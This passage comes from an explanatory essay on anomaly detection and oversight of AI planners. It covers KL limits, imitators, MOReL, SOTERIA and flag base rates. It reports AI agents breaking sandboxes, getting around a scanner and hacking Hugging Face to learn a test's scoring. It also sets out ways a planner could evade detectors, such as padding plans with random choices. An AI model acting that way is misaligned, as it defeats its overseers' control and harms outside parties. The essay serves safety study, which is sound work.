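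He suggests a second check that would treat a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the property the planner is looking for. The year-long burrito would fail this check, although nothing in its recipe looks strange. In effect, the check compares the plan with the other conservative plans the planner could have chosen, so it could flag an outlying result even if the designers had never thought about shelf life.

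Yudkowsky did not define the check formally, and he saw that it might lead to problems of self-reference, since any planned event is special in that the AI planned it. The check also needs a rule for how much longer than the others a recipe must keep before it counts as anomalous, because some recipe will always keep longest. A harmless new way of preserving food could be just as far ahead of the others as the poison.

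### The limits of imitating safe behaviour

Developers of language models already penalize unusual behaviour during reinforcement learning. They train the model to score well but limit how far it departs from a base policy β, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) log₂[π(a)/β(a)],

where π is the policy in training. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger measures, it becomes infinite if the planner ever takes an action that the base policy never takes. If the base policy were a trusted person, any finite limit would rule out everything that person would never do.

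In practice, the base policy is a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this breaks the protection. Suppose people never take an action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1/1,024. A planner that always takes the action then diverges from the imitator by only 10 bits, although it diverges infinitely from people.

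Their main result concerns a Bayesian imitator called ξ, which represents very careful and open-minded learning. It considers every program that could predict people's actions, and gives a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It then shifts weight toward the programs that predict well. Let E be an event that happens for the first time, U the planner's objective and h the history so far. For any target value v below the best achievable score, Theorem 1 guarantees a policy π that scores more than v and whose remaining lifetime divergence, in bits, satisfies

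KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)).

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history, and d is a small constant that covers the code for planning. (The printed theorem divides the sum by log 2, which makes the limit slightly looser.) The theorem means that after any new event that is easy to describe, a nearly optimal policy can stay close to the imitator, no matter how safely the people being imitated behave. This is a problem if a nearly perfect score on an imperfect objective usually requires doing something harmful, as Cohen and colleagues assume.

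The proof adds a short piece of code to each program the imitator considers. The changed program makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then predicts that people will start to pursue U as well as they can. The extra code is Δ bits long, where Δ is the sum on the right of the formula, so each changed program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since E has never happened, both programs have predicted everything equally well, and their relative weights haven't changed. When E happens, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to a complete switch to pursuing U. A planner that makes this switch receives a total penalty of at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

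More training data hardly helps. It makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but Δ becomes unreachable only if new events get hard to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Simple new events arise just from time passing. "It is step 10^1,000,000" is a very short description of a moment that no training data will ever reach, and there are always later moments that are just as easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after developers have collected enormous amounts of data.

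The theorem shows only that the limit permits such a policy, so a weak planner may never find it, and no computer can run the ideal imitator. But the imitator fails because it doesn't rule out possibilities that the data leave open, which is normally good practice.

Measures with an upper limit give even less protection. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to any set of outcomes. If a planner may differ from a trusted policy by up to 0.05 on this measure, it can move 5% of the probability to whichever action scores best, including one the trusted policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that only score-maximizing actions gain probability under such a limit, even if the imitation is perfect. The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger measures presumably share some of this weakness.

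### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument on simulated conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the teacher model's total KL divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) over a whole 256-token conversation.

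With the larger budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added very little. With the smaller budget, the teacher could not ensure empty replies every time, but it used almost all of its budget to move the conversation in that direction.

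A budget of 10 nats allows a planner to choose with certainty something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to statements like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the base model but was more than 10 nats from the people the base model had learned from.

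In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. Behaviour can therefore be strange almost throughout even when the average divergence is low.

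The evidence is modest. It comes from only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. The exploit, silence, was harmless and would be obvious to anyone reading the conversation. Cohen and colleagues also note that silence is simple in itself, so the experiment does not test their claim that high-scoring policies are simple because they score highly. It does support the claim that a planner can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely or never show, and then continue it with little penalty.

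### Why the same gap affects plan scores

A detector that scores a plan by its improbability under a model of normal behaviour has the same weakness. The proof shows that the imitator's probability for a plan is at least 2^(−Δ) times the planner's own probability for it. If the planner commits to one course of action, its own probability is 1, so

s(x) = −log₂ ξ(x) < Δ,

however many steps the plan has.

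Suppose Δ is 40 bits. An ordinary plan with 1,000 steps averaging 1 bit each scores 1,000 bits. A harmful plan of the same length could score less than 40 bits, or less than 0.04 bits per step. A detector that used the total or the average would rate the harmful plan far more normal than the ordinary one.

The largest surprisal at any single step is a better measure here, since most of the total may come from the step where the planner switches, though the planner might be able to spread the switch over several steps, as the silent teacher partly did. A two-sided test could instead flag suspiciously predictable plans. A planner that took this test into account could add harmless random choices, such as file names, until its total looked normal.

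Quantilizing the imitator protects better against hard search than a KL limit of the same size. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful switch a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would make the switch at most once in 10 million choices. Its divergence from the imitator is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A planner constrained only by a 6.6-bit limit on divergence could make the harmful switch about a quarter of the time. This advantage disappears if the quantilizer makes a separate choice at every step, for the reason Taylor gave.

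Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover detectors that measure distances between a network's features or how badly a compressor reconstructs a plan. Those detectors may have different gaps, and there is no comparable guarantee that a planner that searches hard would miss them.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their alternative imitator keeps the set M of hypotheses that still have substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

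ν(a | h) = min over m in M of m(a | h).

Suppose two hypotheses remain. One predicts that a person would choose action A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the other predicts 50% for each. The imitator gives each action the lower of its two predicted probabilities, so A gets 50% and B gets 30%. These add up to 80%, so it asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If an unprecedented event occurs and one hypothesis predicts only A while the other predicts only B, the imitator gives both actions a probability of zero and always asks for help.

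If the correct hypothesis about the person is in M, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any planner within b bits of the imitator is then also within b bits of the person, and can't do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues show that designers can make it as likely as they want that the correct hypothesis stays in M, by keeping hypotheses with smaller weights. But the hypotheses in a larger set disagree more, so the imitator asks for help more often.

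Requests should become rarer with experience, because the cubes of the request probabilities are guaranteed to add up to a finite number over unlimited time. A request probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this guarantee and lead to about 200 requests over the first 10,000 steps. That might be acceptable for a factory robot with a supervisor, but not for an agent that has to act before anyone can reply.

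A plan detector could use the same idea by scoring a plan under each plausible model and keeping the highest surprisal. Suppose nine of ten models assign a plan zero probability and the tenth assigns it 1%. The average probability is 0.1%, which gives a surprisal of only about 10 bits, while the highest surprisal is infinite. A detector that used the highest surprisal would flag far more harmless new plans than one that used the average.

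Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent a planner from reaching the best superhuman performance.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

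A designer can also build the check into the planner's predictions. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) did this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try things out. The agent uses the record to train a model that predicts each action's results. A planner that searches this model freely will find actions that the model wrongly predicts will have excellent results.

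MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a distance α of the truth. When a simulated plan reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a penalty at every later step. The planner then searches this pessimistic version of the world, with no limit on the search.

For every policy π, the value V in the pessimistic model satisfies

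V_model(π) ≤ V_real(π) + [2R/(1 − γ)]·D₀ + [2γR/(1 − γ)²]·α,

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount applied to each later step and D₀ is the error in predicting where the agent starts. Because this holds for every policy, more search can't find one that looks better than it is by more than the two error terms. The detector with a 1% miss rate offers nothing of the kind.

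However, the guarantee is useful only when α is very small, about 0.0001. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy's value lies between −100 and 100. If α is 0.01, the formula's last term is 198, nearly the width of that range, so the formula provides almost no information. Reducing α to 0.0001 lowers the term to about 2.

Nobody can measure α for a real neural network, so the working version of MOReL trains four models and treats a step as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The detector's miss rate is therefore unknown again. Models can agree and all be wrong, as happened with the medical images, and a planner that searches hard will tend to find steps where the models share an error.

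The working version of MOReL did well on four simulated robots that learned to walk or run. On three of them, a planner without the pessimism improved at first, but its real performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of optimization, apparently because it exploited errors in the model. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its predicted performance never rose far above its real performance. It matched or beat the best earlier results in 12 of 20 tests. Its scores depended heavily on the record it learned from. The hopping robot scored 3,642 with a record of a partly trained policy, but 2,354 with a record of random movements.

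Later methods are often less strict. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of cutting the plan off. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other methods that lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. A graded penalty can allow a plan that is risky but excellent, though an exploit with a large enough predicted reward can also outweigh it. In MOReL, a plan that reaches HALT loses all later rewards, so any reward predicted beyond that point makes no difference.

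Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward is correct, so pessimism protects against errors in predicted consequences but not against a bad objective. Pessimism would discourage an extreme solution only if the solution passed through states that the model couldn't predict well. It might not discourage a plan that keeps cars standing still on a ramp, because stationary cars are easy to predict and a record of normal traffic probably contains some.

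### A goal that includes its own check

Gillen's proposal puts the check in the planner's goal. His held-back conditions already avoid the worst of the search arithmetic, since the planner does not select plans for passing them and a failure stops the process. To keep this true of a planner that knows about the conditions, he suggests giving it the goal

u = "g if h, otherwise shut down",

where g is the written goal and h is the statement that g is correctly specified. The only evidence about h comes from a test that the system runs on itself:

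1. It works out which plan it would produce if its goal were simply g.
2. It predicts whether that plan would also satisfy the held-back conditions q.
3. If so, it pursues g. If not, it shuts down.

For example, if the best plan for getting coffee involved ordering from 20 cafés, the system would conclude that its goal contained a loophole and shut down because its own goal required it to.

The system must treat h as a fact that it can discover but not change, like a past event. If it treats h as something it can influence, it may rig the test so that it can keep pursuing g. As a precaution, Gillen would give shutting down a higher value than achieving g, so that a system that did rig the test would rig it in favour of shutting down.

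The scheme also depends on keeping the simulated planner in step 1 unaware of the check. Its world model must predict that its plan will run immediately. If the planner can work out that a test comes first, it will design a plan to pass, and the test will provide no information about g. Gillen thinks this separation is feasible because game-playing programs routinely simulate opponents who know different things. But those opponents are simple compared with a planner that may know how AI developers work, and a plan that involves reading or editing the system's own code could reveal the check.

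A commenter doubted that the outer system would leave the test alone. A system with complete and consistent preferences that prefers one plan for achieving g to another can't also be indifferent between each plan and shutting down. It would then have a reason to make a favourable result more likely. Gillen compared the test to a medical one, which patients don't falsify because they need the true result to decide what to do. The commenter replied that patients value the truth because of what they already want, and that an AI would value it only if it already wanted what its designers wanted. Gillen answered that the goal u is designed to make the truth about h useful even when g is badly written. This holds if the designers can write h as a fact the system can't influence, which Gillen says could be very difficult in an advanced AI.

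## What is a flag worth, and what should follow it?

When dangerous plans are rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the detector is accurate and no planner is searching for plans it misses. Suppose a service runs a million plans, 10 of them dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous plans and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 10 dangerous plans and 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,000 marks a dangerous plan.

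In general, if b is the share of plans that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous plans that the detector flags and f the share of harmless plans that it flags, the share of flags that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The false-alarm rate f has to fall from 1% to about 1 in 100,000 for half the flags to be real. Raising the detection rate d from 99% to 100% would barely help, because it would catch only one more dangerous plan per ten million plans checked.

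### The argument from intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion-detection software. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each appearing in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would still be correct. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, even if it caught every intrusion.

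Even half may be too low a target. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on operators of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would lose all trust in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Some detectors that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to his standard, but every result he found for anomaly detectors had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high. Those anomaly results all came from a single study, so they are weak evidence about anomaly detection as a whole, and they are now very old.

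His standard is still hard to meet. Anthropic's two-stage check on its coding agent wrongly stopped 0.4% of real actions and caught 83% of dangerous ones. At those rates, if 1 action in 100,000 were dangerous, about one flag in 480 would be for a dangerous action.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In the million-plan example, a flagged plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 100,000 for plans overall. Reviewing a flagged plan for $10 is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous plan would do more than about $10,000 of damage. An agent that can reach other companies' servers could easily do that much damage, but one that can only book meeting rooms probably couldn't. However, this calculation assumes that the reviewer will recognize the one dangerous plan after reviewing about a thousand harmless ones, which Axelsson doubted.

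The base-rate argument weakens when dangerous plans are common. If 1 plan in 100 is dangerous, half of the same detector's flags are correct at a false alarm rate of 1%. The relevant base rate is the share of dangerous plans among those the planner chooses, and a planner that optimizes hard for a bad proxy may choose dangerous plans often.

It also weakens when a second check is easy to run. Suppose another detector, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, examines the 10,010 flagged plans. It would again flag about 100 of the false alarms and nearly all the real ones, so about 1 flag in 11 would now be real. A third such detector would leave about one false alarm. In practice, detectors tend to share mistakes, so the second and third would usually remove fewer false alarms than this.

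*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. For an agent, waiting could mean responding only after a second flag in the same session, which would cut false alarms in much the same way as a second detector. But waiting is a poor policy when a plan's first step is the irreversible one.

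### Five responses

| Response | Cost of delay | Assumption about reversibility | What people must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the plan | The task stays undone | People can make up for the missed action later | Little at the time, but someone must handle complaints |
| Return it to the planner | Another round of planning | Nothing irreversible has happened yet | Little, unless the retries run out |
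| Use a safe default | The agent does the task less well | The default is still available and still safe | Which default suits which situation, worked out in advance |
| Ask a person | Minutes to days | The situation can wait | What the plan will do, and why it includes the strange step |
| Shut the agent down | All of its work stops | Stopping partway leaves things in an acceptable state | What went wrong, before anyone restarts it |

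Blocking a plan is simplest before it starts, because nothing has changed yet. Blocking it partway through is riskier. If the detector stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database, both the old copy and the new one may be unusable. Blocking also stops every harmless plan that the detector flags.

Returning the plan is cheap, but it adds search against the detector. Suppose a planner keeps proposing dangerous plans and the detector misses 1% of them at random. With one attempt, the chance that a dangerous plan gets through is 1%. With eight retries, it is

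1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%.

Explaining each rejection can make this worse, because the explanation shows the planner what to change. But an honest agent that made a mistake needs the same explanation to fix it. A limit on retries leaves the planner little room to search for a plan that passes, without ending the task at the first mistake. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, turns to a person after three consecutive blocks.

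False alarms do the least harm when the response to a flag is to switch to a safe default. If a traffic controller goes back to a trusted policy whenever the detector flags its plan, a false alarm rate of 1% means slightly worse driving 1% of the time. But it is hard to find a default that is safe in every situation the agent might be in. Doing nothing is safe for an agent that books restaurants, but not for one that is halfway through adjusting an insulin pump.

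A human reviewer can approve a good plan that the other responses would discard, but only by working out its effects. The plan that kept cars waiting on the ramp might have read "hold merging vehicles until the highway is clear", which sounds sensible. To reject it, a reviewer would have to realize that the highway would never be clear enough. Rejecting every plan that looks puzzling has the same effect as blocking them but takes longer, and trusting the planner's explanation adds little protection. Reviewing the 10,010 flags in the million-plan example at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a year for one full-time employee.

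Shutting down the agent makes sense when a flag suggests that the agent itself is faulty, because its next plan may be just as bad. But shutdown is the most disruptive response to a false alarm, and it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### Rules instead of rarity

Designers can avoid much of the base-rate problem by checking plans against written rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for language-model agents. A language model turns a company's policies into logical formulas, and people check the formulas by hand. An airline might let the agent cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after confirming that the passenger hasn't yet flown.

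For each task, the agent writes its plan as a graph, in which later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones. An automated theorem prover checks that every tool call will receive valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, a plan might look up a reservation and cancel it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The prover rejects this plan before any tool runs, because no step checks whether the passenger has flown. The agent receives the reason and can retry up to eight times.

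If no version of the plan fully passes verification, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one. A separate monitor checks each tool call just before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent consults the plan for another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and work with files. No run with Soteria broke a rule, while no alternative avoided violations in more than 93% of runs. This result follows largely from Soteria's design, since its monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. Its effect on useful work is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation with Soteria, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The figures for retail were 90.4% and 46.5%.

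The results on the file tasks were less favorable. Without any safeguard, the same model completed 30.2% of them, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed fewer tasks overall (18.6%), but more of its work was acceptable. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with this model from $0.32 to about $0.80, mainly because the agent wrote a new plan after each message from the customer.

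Most of the protection came from the monitor, which checks each action just before it runs. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying plans in advance raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. But advance verification can enforce some rules that a check on individual steps can't. For example, one rule required agents to read a file back after writing it. A check on the write step can't establish whether the read will follow, but advance verification can check whether the plan includes it.

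Soteria can accept a new plan that obeys the rules and rejects even a very common plan that breaks one, so novelty causes no false alarms. An anomaly detector would tend to do the reverse. A correct verifier also won't accept a violation just because the planner has tried nine times. But retries can still lead the planner to a plan the rules don't cover. For example, Soteria would approve flooding the workplace unless somebody had written a rule against it.

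He and colleagues wrote between 24 and 41 formulas for each domain in only a few hours, but when they examined the results they found that some rules were missing and others were wrongly written. An open-ended agent would need many more rules. Axelsson notes that security researchers suggested combining detectors for known attacks with detectors for unusual behaviour as early as 1988, and the same combination seems sensible for plans. Rules would stop what people can describe in advance, and an anomaly score could pick out some of the remaining plans for review. The base-rate arithmetic would still apply to those reviews.

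### Monitoring sequences of actions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described checks that the company added after a model that could work alone for long periods misbehaved during limited internal use. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the results on GitHub.

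In another case, a scanner blocked one of the model's steps, and the model changed its approach to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that judging each action separately was no longer enough, for the same reason as in Lin and colleagues' example of the leaked document.

The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, so it detects particular kinds of misconduct rather than unusual behavior in general. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The pause can prevent further actions but not those already taken. The user is a mixed choice of reviewer because they know the task well but presumably want it finished.

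OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems generous for one miss, in which the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The command did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It also adjusted the monitor to interrupt users less, but published no miss or false-alarm rates.

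### The Hugging Face attack

A much larger failure took place the same month, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents with tasks they couldn't solve looked for other ways to pass. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Breaking into another company to pass a test is close to what this field means by an extreme solution.

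OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, lists several occasions on which people at the company noticed something:

| Date | What they noticed | How | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an unauthorized message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed it | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Systematic probing of the internal network | An alert from a security tool | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
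| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software server | An alert after the server failed | Staff took the server offline and closed the known routes; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to that server | An alert from a security tool | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's account mentions no alert on those three days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

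All four discoveries came after the behaviour had begun. Network controls blocked some connections, but they enforced fixed restrictions, and nothing reviewed the agents' plans or tool calls before they ran. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities.

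The 19 July alert is the closest thing to anomaly detection in this history, since it concerned unusual activity. OpenAI doesn't explain how the tool identified activity as unusual, and it doesn't attribute any part of the discovery to scoring plans for unusualness.

Low base rates don't explain why the earlier warnings failed. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. If there were 30,000 agents, 4% used the board. If a detector had caught 99% of those agents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 80% of its flags would have been correct.

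The warnings were also correct. On 27 June, staff worked out that agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. After the alert on 5 July, they treated the problem mainly as a compromised server and repaired it. Agents found another route within days, much as one would expect from the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

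### Would a check before each action have helped?

OpenAI's coding product has an optional auto-review mode. In this mode, a second model examines tool calls that need special permissions. It does this before they run, and it blocks risky ones or asks the user. When OpenAI applied the mode to records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

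Both claims are plausible, but the company made them with hindsight, and the first rests on preliminary experiments. Neither includes a false alarm rate. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a block, which matters because these agents were unusually persistent. METR did not test the claims because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of its investigation.

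OpenAI has since changed what follows a flag. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

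Responding within an hour would have been soon enough to limit the attack, because the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. But an hour would have been too slow to stop some individual steps. On 11 July, an agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face three minutes after uploading the file that exposed it, and only a check before the upload could have prevented that.

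Stopping the agents was also only part of the work. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

The incident also suggests how much material reviewers would face. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A person asked to approve an agent's next step within 30 minutes would need a far shorter account of what the agent was doing, and a reason to trust that account.
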